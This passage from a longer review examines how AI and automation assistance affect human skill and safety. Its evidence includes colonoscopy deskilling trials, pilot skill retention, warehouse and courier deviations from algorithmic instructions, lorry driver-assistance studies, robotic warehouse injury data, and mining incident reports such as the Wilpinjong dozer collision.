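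Budzyń and colleagues warn against judging the AI by the later period alone. Detection in that period was 22.4% without AI and 25.3% with it, but if using AI had already lowered the unaided rate, that difference would overstate the AI's benefit. The same error could occur in a factory trial in which the same inspectors alternate between assisted and unaided shifts.

The Polish study attracted wide attention partly because there were so few others like it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in this study.

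### A Norwegian trial that removed the AI

Doctors in the Polish study used AI on some days and worked without it on others, so it was never fully withdrawn. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a withdrawal design. In this Norwegian study, 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three successive phases: before AI, with AI and after its removal. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.

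| | Unaided, before AI | With AI | Unaided, after AI arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Polish figures are for adenomas and the Norwegian ones are for polyps of at least 5 millimetres, so only the changes along each row are comparable. AI clearly helped the inexperienced Norwegian doctors while they had it. Neither group's unaided rate changed significantly between the first phase and the last.

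Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies may be right, if the loss appears during the period when people work with AI and fades after that period ends. That pattern would fit a change of habit better than a loss of ability. A doctor who is used to seeing the software's box may search less actively on a day without it, then go back to searching as before once AI is no longer part of the job. An earlier experiment cited by both papers found that doctors' eyes moved less when the software was on.

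The Norwegian result does not rule out a loss of the size reported in Poland. The confidence interval for experienced doctors is consistent with a fall in their detection rate from 28% to about 23%, or a rise to about 31%. The average could also obscure a short-lived loss. These doctors performed about 174 examinations each in the final phase, so a drop of 6 points over the first 30 would lower the average by only 1 point. The experienced doctors also showed no measurable improvement with the AI, so they may never have depended on it enough to lose skill.

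The time between phases is a bigger problem for the inexperienced doctors, whose examinations in the first and last phases were about 17 months apart on average. They would normally have improved over that period, so finding no change after adjusting for differences between patients could mean that they learned less than they would have without AI. Three of the seven also performed 25 or fewer examinations after the AI was removed. A comparison group of trainees who never had AI would have shown how much improvement to expect.

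### Which skills fade first

Pilots who supervise automation do not lose all their flying skills at the same rate. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft and scan the instruments well, even when they said they rarely practised these skills. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

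The experiment had no record of the pilots' earlier performance, so it measured their remaining skill, not how much they had lost. But the pattern matches research on skills that people stop using altogether. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 results from 53 articles and found almost no loss straight after training, but a loss of 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without practice. A loss that large would lower an average trainee to the level of the bottom 8% of newly trained people. People retained their skill better on physical tasks and tasks that depend on speed than on mental tasks and tasks that depend on accuracy.

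The one-year figure is only a rough guide. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a much larger meta-analysis with 1,344 effect sizes, points out that earlier reviews drew on a modest number of studies, most with short gaps between training and testing.

For hazardous work, this suggests that a dozer operator may keep the feel of the controls for longer than a control-room operator keeps the ability to diagnose an unusual fault. Diagnosis is also the task that AI recommenders take over. However, people with assistance keep working and still see the plant every day. Confirming a correct diagnosis may preserve some of the skill needed to make one, though none of these studies measured how much.

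Workers can lose a skill even when they do related work every day. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2018 study in which Tapani Rinta-Kahila's team examined accountants who had relied on an automated accounting system for more than a decade. When the accountants lost the system, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. They had done accounting work throughout, but the software had handled those tasks. The system used no AI, and there is no measure of the accountants' earlier ability, but the case covers a far longer period than any of the AI experiments.

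### Whether skills return, and when their loss does no harm

How quickly performance recovers would help show what was lost. Inspectors who return to normal within a few shifts had probably just stopped searching carefully, while those who need weeks of retraining had lost knowledge or ability. The AI studies so far cannot distinguish between these cases. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) note in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* that early studies of AI use have not established a lasting decline after people stop using it. The Norwegian trial offers some hope that experienced people recover, but its doctors may never have lost any skill. People who never had the skill cannot recover it and must learn it for the first time.

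Losing a skill does little harm if the assistance seldom fails, its failures are obvious and the work can wait. If the AI on a snowshoe line breaks down, the factory can put the snowshoes aside until someone repairs it. Scientific American cites satellite navigation as a technology that has eroded a skill, but a lorry driver who can no longer plan a route can usually park and phone the depot. But an operator whose recommender stops during a pressure fault cannot wait for a repair. A plant could still accept the loss of skill if an automatic shutdown made the process safe without the operator's help and did not depend on the same sensors or software as the recommender.

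A breakdown prompts workers to call a specialist, but wrong advice does not, so the skill of recognising a wrong answer is much harder to do without. Participants in the snowshoe and colonoscopy studies knew they were working without the AI because it had been removed openly. A worker with weakened skills may do even worse when the AI is running but giving wrong advice.

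## Field studies of warehouses, ports and lorry drivers

Most logistics workers are never tested to see what they can do without AI assistance. They use it every shift for months or years, often against a quota or a deadline, and managers can see how fast they work. Researchers study them through company records, lorry cab cameras, surveys and long periods of observation. These methods capture habits and pressures that a ninety-minute experiment cannot reproduce, but researchers seldom decide who gets the assistance and often don't know which of its outputs were wrong.

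### Packers who choose a bigger box

In the Chinese retailer Alibaba's warehouses, software tells packers which items to put in which box, and in what order, to try to waste as little space as possible. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* that packers departed from the instructions for 5.8% of packages, which made packing slower overall.

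They distinguish two kinds of departure. In an information deviation, the packer has information the software lacks and a better solution. The software might have the wrong dimensions for a bulky item, for example, so the packer is right to reject its advice. In a complexity deviation, the packer cannot or will not carry out the plan exactly, perhaps because everything fits only if each item is turned a particular way. This looks like underreliance, though a plan that takes two minutes of rearranging may be bad advice for someone with a queue of orders.

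The 5.8% figure alone is almost no use for measuring misplaced reliance. Suppose the software's instructions are wrong for 3% of packages. If packers reject all of those instructions, and also reject correct instructions for another 2.8% of packages, their overreliance rate is zero. If they instead follow every wrong instruction and reject only correct ones, the rate is 100%. Packers depart from the instructions for 5.8% of packages in both cases, and a company's records usually aren't enough to distinguish the two.

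Sun and colleagues then ran an experiment that randomly assigned Alibaba's orders to the old algorithm or a new one. The new algorithm used machine learning to predict which packages a packer was likely to move to a larger box, and changed the instructions for those packages in advance. For those packages, packers switched to a larger box 23.8% of the time, compared with 29.5% under the old instructions, and average packing time fell by 4.5%.

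The instructions had changed, so the drop in the override rate did not necessarily mean that packers trusted the software more. A manager who looked only at that rate could easily misread it. The change probably also wasted some space, since packers had kept to the original box for about 70% of these packages.

Software that anticipates workers' overrides would need more care in dangerous work. If forklift drivers keep leaving a suggested route because it crosses a blind corner, software that learns from their detours makes the warehouse safer. But if they are cutting through a pedestrian area to save time, it could turn the shortcut into an official instruction.

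### Couriers and pickers who leave the route

Workers seem to resist route instructions much more than packing instructions. In a 2018 student project on a soft-drink company's deliveries in Mexico and the United States, Li and Phillips found that drivers with more customers to visit were more likely to lengthen the route by leaving the planned order. *Human Agency in Last Mile Delivery* (Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul, 2025) reports that 75% of deliveries in that project did not follow the planned order.

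Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul studied 1.4 million parcel deliveries in Shanghai over six months. They trained a model to predict travel times, calculated the fastest route through each courier's remaining stops, and compared the next stop on that route with the one the courier chose. Couriers chose the stop on the fastest route far more often than any other, but a stop's nearness influenced their choice even more. They favoured nearby stops most strongly in rush hour and when they had many parcels left. By the model's predictions, the median route took 54% longer than the best one, and inexperienced couriers lost the most time.

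This may not be underreliance, because the researchers didn't know what navigation tools the couriers had, and some couriers may never have seen the fastest route. Actual travel times also exceeded predicted times by a median of 51%. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul take this to mean that couriers had no better information about traffic than the model. It could also mean that the model left out things that slow couriers down, in which case its best routes were worse than they seemed.

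Leroy, Caris and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical analysis of factors contributing to deviations from routing guidelines*, analysed 2,448,000 picks (retrievals of a product from a warehouse shelf) over two years. Workload, congestion, aisle layout and the number of picks already completed all helped to predict when pickers would leave the set route. A picker who avoids a crowded aisle may be preventing a collision as well as saving time, but the records don't include pickers' reasons.

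One response is to give people routes they are more likely to follow. De Lombaert, Leroy and colleagues (2026) used a computer simulation in *When practice catches up with planning* and found that simple routing rules could compete with mathematically optimal routes once pickers sometimes strayed from both. Earlier simulations had favoured optimal routes even after allowing for deviations. The new result depends on matching each rule to a suitable storage layout, and nobody has yet confirmed it with real pickers.

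Company records also contain only what workers choose to enter. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul cite a 2024 study by Arora and colleagues in which delivery drivers marked parcels as failed deliveries without having tried to deliver them. They also cite Ibanez and Toffel (2020), who found that food-safety inspectors reported fewer violations late in the working day and when an inspection was likely to make them finish late. Those inspectors had no AI, but the same pressure could lead an inspector with AI to check its all-clear carefully in the morning and accept it without checking late in the day, a change that few laboratory experiments would reveal.

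### Where lorry drivers look

Driving assistance takes over more of the task than a packing instruction does, and a lapse can be fatal. Adaptive cruise control, one of the simpler forms, holds a set speed and slows the lorry when the vehicle ahead is slower, while the driver steers. Grove (2018), in *Examining visual behavior of drivers while using adaptive cruise control*, sampled 3,000 half-minute video clips from 150 lorries in normal commercial use.

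| | Seconds looking away, per 30 seconds | Average length of a glance away (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Following a vehicle, adaptive cruise control | 6.1 | 1.07 |
| Following a vehicle, no cruise control | 5.3 | 0.97 |
| Not following, ordinary cruise control | 6.7 | 1.09 |
| Not following, no cruise control | 6.1 | 1.01 |

When following another vehicle, drivers looked away for longer at a time with adaptive cruise control than without it, but not more often. The difference was small, since a vehicle at 90 km/h travels 2.5 metres in a tenth of a second. Drivers choose when to turn cruise control on, and they may do so mostly on easy stretches where looking away is safer. Grove mentions that a few drivers may have taken much longer glances, which the averages would not show.

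Newer systems steer as well as control speed. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Truck Drivers’ Defensive Driving*, tested one on an 802-kilometre commercial route in China that took almost eleven hours. Three professional drivers each drove the route twice with assistance and twice without. The researchers examined 868 occasions when the lorry approached a slip road from which another vehicle might join. They recorded whether the driver changed lane, sped up, slowed down or got ready to act, for example by resting a foot on the brake.

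The drivers were more defensive with assistance, whereas complacency would have made them less so. When the slip road was empty, their odds of taking a defensive action were about eight times as high with assistance as without it. When a vehicle was approaching on the slip road, the odds did not differ significantly. Drivers also responded earlier with assistance. Their first response came later as the day went on when they had no assistance, but its timing stayed about the same when they did.

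Part of the eightfold difference may come from how the researchers counted actions. Many of the actions with assistance were preparations, such as putting a foot on the accelerator. A driver without assistance usually has a foot there already, so the researchers might not have recorded the same readiness. This problem could also affect the finding about earlier responses.

The larger problem is that only three people took part. Each had used such systems for more than two years, and the researchers had screened them for safety. The study recorded hundreds of events, but three drivers are too few to show how much drivers vary, so the paper's narrow margins of error are not reliable. The result is best read as evidence that experienced professionals can stay alert with this assistance, at least while cameras are filming their eyes, hands and feet.

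Drowsiness reduced defensive driving in both conditions. Each additional percentage point of time drivers spent with their eyes nearly closed cut the odds of a defensive action by 23%. Assistance might therefore help if it reduces fatigue. *The Influence of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Fatigue Development* (2025) reports that long-haul lorry drivers on real roads were significantly less tired with assistance. Huang and colleagues note that studies of car drivers have tended to find the reverse, and suggest that a heavy lorry takes more effort to control, so handing over some of the work saves a lorry driver more energy.

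There is much less evidence on secondary tasks, such as using a phone, among commercial drivers with assistance that both steers and controls speed. The best on-road studies followed private motorists. The AAA Foundation's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior* found that motorists did more secondary tasks as they got used to the test vehicles, but the increase was similar with and without the automation in use. In a separate survey, motorists with more experience of such systems felt more comfortable driving without monitoring them closely. Sheldon reports that in another on-road study, motorists' trust rose over time, but there was no statistical link between how much they used the features and how often they had safety-critical events.

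Lorry drivers may behave differently from other drivers, because they drive for a living and can lose their jobs for using a phone at the wheel. FMCSA, the US agency that regulates lorry safety, has announced a simulator study of about 100 commercial drivers. It will examine secondary tasks and the handover of control.

### Switching the assistance off

Many lorry drivers rely too little on their assistance systems. ETSC's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026) describes a survey of more than 500 lorry drivers for the German Road Safety Council. It found that 59% did not use their assistance systems continuously. While 56% turned off lane keeping, only 5% turned off emergency braking. About 53% found the warnings, errors and interventions distracting or annoying, which is consistent with the false-alarm calculations for building sites.

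Trans.info's *More than half of truck drivers disable driver assistance systems* reports that almost 80% of the drivers considered the systems useful, so dislike in principle doesn't seem to be the main reason for switching them off. Nearly 37% had little or no trust in them, however. About 32% had received no instruction in how to use them, and another 45% had learned informally from colleagues. A driver who turns off lane keeping in roadworks, where it could follow old markings, may be relying on it appropriately. The survey recorded what drivers switched off, so it can't show how often switching off was a mistake.

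Crash records are better evidence of whether assistance makes lorries safer overall. Before 2024, estimates of its benefits came from trials of 50 to 150 lorries each and from fleets' anecdotes, according to FMCSA's *ADAS Crash Safety Analyses via OBMS Data*. The US Department of Transportation's *Empirical Study Found Trucks with Lane Departure Warning Technology Had 21 Percent* (2024) reports a later analysis of 54,250 lorries from 117 fleets, covering 5.72 billion miles.

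| Equipment | Crash rate compared with lorries without it |
|---|---|
| Forward collision warning, without automatic braking | about 30% lower |
| Forward collision warning with automatic braking | about 40% lower |
| Lane departure warning | 21% lower |

These figures already include crashes caused by drivers who trusted the equipment too much. If the equipment caused the whole difference, any such carelessness must have caused fewer crashes than the warnings and braking prevented. But the lorries dated from 2005 to 2021, and those with the equipment may have been newer or have belonged to fleets that trained their drivers better. Every lorry also had a monitoring system that uploaded video after events such as hard braking, and drivers who know a manager may watch could be more careful than others.

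The results for lane departure warnings do not extend to lane keeping systems, whose effect on crashes the analysis did not measure. A warning sounds when the lorry drifts but leaves the steering to the driver, so the driver keeps practising and has a reason to watch the road. A lane keeping system steers continuously, which gives the driver less to do.

Crashes are also too rare to count in small studies. The fleets in the analysis had roughly one recorded crash per 555,000 miles. The three Chinese drivers covered about 6,000 miles in total. At that rate, researchers would need to repeat the study about 90 times to expect a single crash. On-road studies therefore count glances and pedal movements, although nobody knows exactly how these relate to crashes.

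### Novices whom experts no longer need

Matt Beane, who studies work and technology at the University of California, Santa Barbara, has observed people using new technology in factories, warehouses, operating theatres and bomb squads. MIT Sloan's *The War Between Technological Productivity and Human Skill* describes one of his cases, in which a trainee surgeon connects the patient to a surgical robot, then watches the operation from a console in the corner. The trainee would once have operated alongside a senior surgeon.

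Senior surgeons used to need a trainee's help, and trainees learned by giving it. With the robot, the surgeon can do the job alone and finish sooner. Trainees are slower and make mistakes, so experts have a reason to leave them out once their help is optional. Beane says an expert's practical answer to when a novice should be involved is "likely never". Bomb squads changed in a similar way when robots took over tasks that junior members once did for the lead technician.

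Unlike in the snowshoe experiment, the technology here helps the expert, and the trainee loses practice without relying on it. Checking whether trainees use AI sensibly would not reveal the problem, and neither would checking the expert's results, since the patient may receive excellent care. The harm comes years later, when the hospital needs another expert.

Observation of this kind is good at showing how people lose the chance to learn, which a one-hour experiment would miss, but it doesn't measure how much less skilled they become. The surgical robot is also the surgeon's instrument, not an AI that gives advice. Beane has since co-founded a company that aims to measure the trade-off between skill and productivity for employers. The company could supply the missing measurements, but it also gives Beane a commercial interest in the problem.

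### Dockers who oversee machines

Container ports show the same change over a longer period, but the evidence there is thin. The international federation of transport workers' unions (ITF, 2025) estimates that only about 7% of container ports are highly automated. *New technologies and the transformation of work and skills* (Oyaro Gekara and Thanh Nguyen, 2018), a qualitative study of Australian terminals, describes computers and robots as displacing workers and disrupting both the organisation of work and the skills it requires.

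ITF's *Automation and digitalisation* describes dockers moving from operating machinery to overseeing it, and notes that what companies market as port automation is sometimes remote control. The difference matters for skill because a crane driver who works from an office still has to judge the load and its swing through a camera, while someone who oversees automatic cranes may do so only when one stops. Before the change, experienced dockers often teach the automation engineers how the job works. The system may therefore start with supervisors who know the work by hand and lose them as they retire, as Bainbridge warned about process plants.

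In the opinion of ten experts interviewed for *Automated container terminal*, automated terminals need people who can solve problems, think creatively and apply theory in practice. None of these port studies tested whether dockers who oversee cranes can still operate them, or whether new recruits can diagnose a fault as well as former crane drivers can. The studies support the claim that the work has changed, but not any estimate of skill erosion.

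AI is also starting to manage dockers rather than help them with tasks. The Maritime Union of Australia says the terminal operator DP World is testing AI to draw up their work schedules, according to The Maritime Executive's *Australian Dockers Push Back on Automation and AI on the Waterfront*. Such a system could harm workers by scheduling long hours or short breaks, even if they never relied on its judgment.

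### Injuries from a faster pace

Robotic warehouses show that an injury near an automated system need not involve misplaced reliance. At some Amazon warehouses, robots do much of the lifting and long-distance carrying, while people pick and pack. In *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (2023), Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran found 40% fewer severe injuries at warehouses with robots than at those without, but 77% more non-severe ones. Their data covered more than 140 US warehouses from 2016 to 2020, according to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*.

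Severe injuries were those that made people miss work, such as broken bones. Non-severe injuries included sprains, strains and repetitive-motion problems, which often led to lighter duties. Given these percentages, the total number of injuries rises unless more than about two thirds of injuries were severe before.

George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025) attributes the extra injuries at warehouses with robots to a faster pace and less varied work. Non-severe injuries rose most sharply in busy periods, such as Amazon's Prime Day sale and the winter holidays. The researchers also read thousands of workers' online posts. Workers alongside robots found the job less exhausting, but some had to pick items two to three times as fast as workers in older warehouses. If the pace doubles while non-severe injuries per worker rise by 77%, such injuries per item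 picked fall by about 11%, so a company could report safer picking even though its workers were getting hurt more often.

Other figures conflict on whether robotic sites are more dangerous. OnLabor's *Amazon’s Approach to Robotics Is Seriously Injuring Warehouse Workers* reports a union coalition's calculation that Amazon's robotic sites had 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers in 2019, over 54% more than its other sites. Amazon states that its robotic sites had lower rates of recordable incidents and lost-time incidents than its other sites in 2022. Both the coalition and Amazon have an interest in the answer, and their figures cover different years. The coalition may also have counted some injuries as serious that Burtch and colleagues classed as non-severe. Simple comparisons can also mislead because robotic sites may differ from the others in size, age or the goods they handle.

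A useful test is whether the injury would still have happened if the machine had given only correct outputs. A picker who strains a shoulder reaching for the 400th item of the hour would still have strained it, because the robots were working as intended. Training in how to question the software would not help this picker, who needs a lower quota or more varied tasks. A lorry driver who crashes because lane keeping followed the wrong markings might not have crashed if it had followed the right ones, so this driver needs a better system or a reason to keep watching it.

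Some injuries could have both causes. Some Amazon workers wrote that the repetitive work made them "zone out", and a person who has zoned out might miss a robot's mistake. Drivers on a tight schedule might check a suggested route less carefully and drive it faster. To separate the causes, a researcher would need to know what guidance the system gave the worker before the injury and whether it was correct. Counts of sprains, fractures and lost days do not include this information.

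## Incident records from mines, ships and robot cells

Accident investigators can sometimes establish details that injury counts leave out, such as which mode a machine was in and what the people around it believed. Mining has some of the most detailed incident records for automated vehicles. Haight and Burgess-Limerick (2023) gathered these records in *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective* for NIOSH, the US research institute for workplace safety. They visited ten mines in Australia, Chile, Sweden and the United States and looked for incident reports worldwide, but found detailed ones only in Australia.

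A database from Western Australia's mining regulator holds short summaries of incidents that mines reported between January 2010 and May 2021. Sixty-one involved automated equipment, with haul trucks in 53 and drill rigs in the other eight. The summaries give little sign that this equipment used machine learning, so they are mostly evidence about automation rather than AI.

### A switch that nobody noticed

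Mode confusion can begin with an unnoticed switch, a wrong belief about who has control, or a machine that restarts by itself. In June 2014, a "check driver" was in the cab of an automated truck, calibrating it as it travelled along a haul road. The truck ran up onto a windrow, a bank of earth like those that line many mine roads. According to the regulator's summary, the check driver appears to have accidentally switched the truck to manual 15 seconds earlier. At 40 km/h, a truck would cover about 170 metres in that time.

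Haight and Burgess-Limerick classify this as a mode error. The driver probably made two mistakes, first operating the wrong control and then failing to notice that the truck was no longer steering itself. Only the second is mode confusion. It is unclear from the summary whether the driver missed a warning in the cab or never had one.

Such switches also happen with simpler machines. Haight and Burgess-Limerick searched 91,957 injuries and near misses at US mines from 2010 to 2020 and found 76 that seemed to involve automation, none of them with automated mining equipment. In most of the 76, they report, someone changed the machine's mode by bumping a control, or changed it deliberately without knowing which mode was engaged. The equipment included conveyors, automatic doors and machines that stack pallets. Some people broke arms or legs.

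However, the two examples they print fit this description poorly. In one, a colleague had adjusted a welder's automatic face shield without the welder knowing, and the flash burned the welder's eyes. In the other, a control box for automatic doors swung back and hit a passenger on the cheek, which has nothing to do with modes. The number of true mode errors among the 76 is therefore uncertain.

### A crew that lost track of who was steering

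In August 2017, the US destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The ship used no AI, but its crew had lost track of which console controlled the steering. The helmsman was struggling to manage both the steering and the engines, so the captain ordered a sailor at the next console to take over the engines. During the transfer, the steering moved to that console too, and nobody realised. When the original controls stopped responding, the helmsman reported a loss of steering.

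The steering still worked, but from the other console. When the crew then tried to slow down, they reduced power on only one side because the two engine controls were not linked. This turned the ship further into the tanker's path, and the vessels collided about three minutes after the helmsman's report.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019), in *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC*, found that the destroyer was in a backup steering mode that let one console take over steering without confirmation from the other. It mainly blamed the Navy's poor oversight, which had left the crew with too little training and inadequate procedures. The helmsman noticed the change in steering control at once but mistook it for a breakdown, an error that leads a worker to respond to the wrong emergency.

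A driver who knows who is steering can still be wrong about what other machines can detect. In October 2018, a worker restarted a driverless truck that had stopped on a ramp and drove it away by hand. The truck did not start broadcasting its position immediately, and nothing in the cab showed the delay. A second driverless truck was passing from behind and could not stop in time. Haight and Burgess-Limerick conclude that every component worked as intended. The worker could have avoided the collision only by knowing about the delay.

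### Trucks that started again by themselves

In December 2019, two workers went to board two driverless trucks that had stopped in an open pit in Western Australia. According to *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021) from DMIRS, the state's mining regulator, a trailer that provided wireless coverage had failed, and staff believed the trucks had lost their connection and could not start again on their own.

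In fact, the trucks were still connected. They had stopped because the control system had placed a protective zone around nearby vehicles that had lost their connections. This put the trucks in "exception" mode, in which they wait for the obstruction to clear and then carry on. Even when stationary, they were safe to approach only in another mode, called "suspended".

Meanwhile, staff deactivated the vehicles in the area. When they deactivated the last one that had lost its connection, its protective zone disappeared and the trucks resumed their last command. The horns sounded twice and the trucks moved forward. One worker got into the cab and took control, and the other moved aside as the second truck drove past.

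DMIRS found that the workers had not identified the trucks' mode or looked at the lights that showed it, and that the trucks could not detect a person about to board. It was less certain that earlier communication faults contributed, saying they "may have desensitised" the workers. Haight and Burgess-Limerick add that all systems functioned as designed, which is true of the trucks, but the event began with a failed trailer.

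According to the original database summary, the trucks had lost communication, but investigators later found that this was wrong. Haight and Burgess-Limerick quote a fuller investigation for only a few of the 61 incidents, so some of the other summaries may contain similar mistakes.

Australia's Mining Monthly's *Implications of an autonomous truck incident* describes another restart, at the Goonyella coal mine in Queensland in August 2023. After the trucks' communications failed, an excavator operator lowered the bucket to the ground and left the cab. Communications returned while the operator was climbing back in. A truck that had already received its loading position reversed into the excavator before the operator could move the boom away. Nobody was hurt.

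Queensland's chief inspector of coal mines said the equipment had no defects, and the inspectorate told mines to review how they restart after an outage. The article doesn't say what the operator expected the truck to do, so calling this mode confusion would be a guess. The operator may have thought the truck could not move, or may have known it could and expected a warning first.

Sometimes the machine is at fault. At Fortescue's Christmas Creek mine in February 2019, a reversing autonomous truck lost its Wi-Fi connection and stopped. When the connection returned, the truck's sensors detected a parked truck behind it, but it still reversed into that truck. The company's chief executive denied any failure of the autonomous system. Haight and Burgess-Limerick think there was clearly some kind of communications error, but the regulator's one-sentence summary gives no cause.

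Factory robots pose a similar danger to people who enter their cells to repair them. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched national death records by keyword and found 41 cases. In 78% of them, a robot moving under its own power struck the person, often during maintenance. Some of these people may have thought the robot was off or unable to move, and others may have knowingly left the power on to find a fault, but death records seldom show which.

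### Driving into a truck's path

The most common incident in the Western Australian database was a person driving into the path of a driverless truck. The control system reserves a stretch of road ahead of each truck, and screens in other vehicles show this path. In 18 incidents, a water cart, grader, pickup or other crewed vehicle entered the path and the truck braked. Seven of the 18 ended in a collision. The real proportion of collisions is probably much lower, because a mine is more likely to report a collision than a truck that stopped in time.

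The screens did not always help. One water-cart driver saw an approaching truck on the screen, judged that there was enough room and collided with it. Another misread a truck's position on the map and stopped three metres from it. A third driver was looking at a screen mounted between the front seats and missed what was happening on the road. Like the headsets in the pipe-fitting experiment, a screen meant to inform workers can distract them from a hazard.

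WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* describes a 2014 collision between a truck and a water cart. The control room had directed the truck to turn right at an intersection that existed in the software but had no signs or markings on the ground. The water cart was coming the other way, and its driver suffered minor injuries. WorkSafe WA found that the mine had poor procedures for changing roads in the control system, and that the water cart's driver was not fully aware of the truck's path.

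Haight and Burgess-Limerick infer that the event started with the driver's loss of situation awareness. That is accurate but incomplete. The mine had told nobody about the new intersection, so only the screen could have shown the driver that the truck would turn there.

They also infer overreliance in one near miss. In January 2018, a truck slowed and began turning right at an intersection. An oncoming light vehicle failed to give way and drove through, passing less than 10 metres from the truck, which braked to a stop. The light vehicle's driver neither stopped nor reported the event, which was discovered only through recordings from the truck.

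Haight and Burgess-Limerick find it hard to believe that anyone could fail to notice a haul truck that close. They think the driver probably cut in front of it deliberately, trusting it to stop. This would resemble the roofing experiment, in which people took more risk when they had more protection. But the summary includes no explanation from the driver, who may have misjudged the turn and kept quiet for fear of punishment. If drivers rely on trucks to stop, the habit is especially dangerous on wet roads. The database has ten incidents in which driverless trucks lost their grip, usually on roads wet from rain or recent watering.

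### The bulldozer collision at Wilpinjong

On 27 May 2019, a semi-autonomous bulldozer reversed into an excavator at Peabody's Wilpinjong coal mine in New South Wales. The NSW Resources Regulator's *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and an excavator* (2019) presents the findings of a team from the regulator, the mine and its workforce.

The dozers were clearing rock from a strip about 300 metres long, divided into 30 slots. Each dozer pushed material along its slot and then reversed towards a rock face. The excavator worked at the foot of the rock face, behind the slots, and piled loose material into a windrow between itself and the dozers. Mine rules barred crewed machines from any slot where a dozer was working, but no automatic system enforced this.

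Neither the dozers nor their supervisor had an electronic position for the 120-tonne excavator. The excavator had never been fitted with the dozers' collision-avoidance system, and a damaged sensor had disabled its other location system. Its operator relied on radio contact and on seeing the dozers.

After a meal break, the excavator operator discussed the afternoon's work with the trainee supervising the dozers and with the trainee's instructor. The operator planned to start in the north and work south. Nobody confirmed where each of the three dozers was, and the operator believed they had all moved to the southern end during the break. One was still working in slot 16, about 50 metres from the others.

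At about 1.40 pm, the excavator passed the end of the windrow and entered slot 16. Piled dirt had hidden the dozer there from the excavator's operator, who was facing the other way. The trainee had been watching a second dozer, then switched to the third when it stopped, to look for the fault. The dozer in slot 16 finished a push, reversed and struck the back of the excavator, shoving it about 1.5 metres into the rock face.

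The dozer did not recognise the collision. It kept reversing towards its programmed position and struck the excavator several more times, until its tracks slipped and the control system stopped it about 14 seconds after the first contact. The excavator operator tried to call for help, but other radio traffic blocked the channel. The operator was unhurt but needed rescuing because the collision had damaged the ladder.

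This was more a loss of situation awareness than mode confusion, because the excavator operator was wrong about where the dozers were, not about their mode. The investigators also found that, before the collision, inspections had missed the gap in the windrow, staff had not reset the cameras that overlooked the area, and some workers lacked up-to-date training. The mine had identified collision avoidance as a possible safeguard in its risk assessment, but had decided it was not reasonably practicable.

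Haight and Burgess-Limerick argue that the information was available on the supervisor's screen, but the display made it hard to follow several machines at once, so it is understandable that the trainee missed the danger. The regulator's team did not list the display's design among the causes, though it noted that the overhead cameras shared a screen with another system.

Afterwards, the mine fitted the excavator with a system that tracks it and the dozers by GPS. An alert sounds if a dozer comes within 25 metres of the excavator's centre, and the dozer stops automatically at 20 metres or if the excavator enters its slot. Everyone who enters the area now carries a portable device that can stop every dozer within 400 metres. The mine also gave the overhead cameras their own screen and required crewed machines to stay at least two slots from a working dozer. Peabody told Australia's Mining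 Monthly that all the technical changes were in place before the regulator published its report.

The automatic stop matters more than the alert because a dozer travelling at 5 km/h would cover the 5 metres between the two boundaries in less than four seconds, leaving a supervisor busy with another machine little time to react. The new system would probably have prevented this collision even if everyone had made the same mistakes. But staff can override a stop for 30 seconds to recover a dozer, and the mine no longer needs the windrow, so a failed sensor could remove more of the protection than before. The mine now checks the system before each operation.

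A similar misunderstanding can occur when a person is driving the truck. The NSW Resources Regulator's *Haul truck collides with an excavator* (2025) describes a collision on 20 February 2025 in which a truck driver reversed towards an excavator. The driver believed the excavator operator had agreed to this by radio, but had been talking to someone else. The excavator operator saw the truck coming but could not get out of the way. Automation would remove this conversation, but at Wilpinjong the people around the machines still had to tell each other where they were working.

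### What mine staff say about skill and workload

The Western Australian database contains one incident that Haight and Burgess-Limerick suggest may reflect a loss of manual driving skill. In February 2018, a worker who was inspecting and calibrating a driverless truck drove it a short distance manually and parked it. The truck then rolled forward and hit a light vehicle. The incident summary does not state the worker's experience or the condition of the brakes. The worker may never have been a truck driver, or may have forgotten a step.

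Their interviews give stronger grounds for concern. Staff at one underground mine reported that people had lost manual drilling skills since automation. The automated drills still could not cope with all types of ground, so workers had to take over in the most difficult conditions. At another mine, an operator stayed underground with the automated drill for this reason. Control-room staff who ran ore trains from the surface expected problems when experienced colleagues retired, because newcomers found it hard to learn about underground equipment they never saw. These accounts are close to what Bainbridge predicted in 1983, though nobody had tested the workers' skills.

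Some mines still give workers hands-on practice. Crews at an automated coal face took turns working underground and in the surface control room, which preserved their knowledge of the machinery. Haight and Burgess-Limerick expect further automation to reduce opportunities for such practice.

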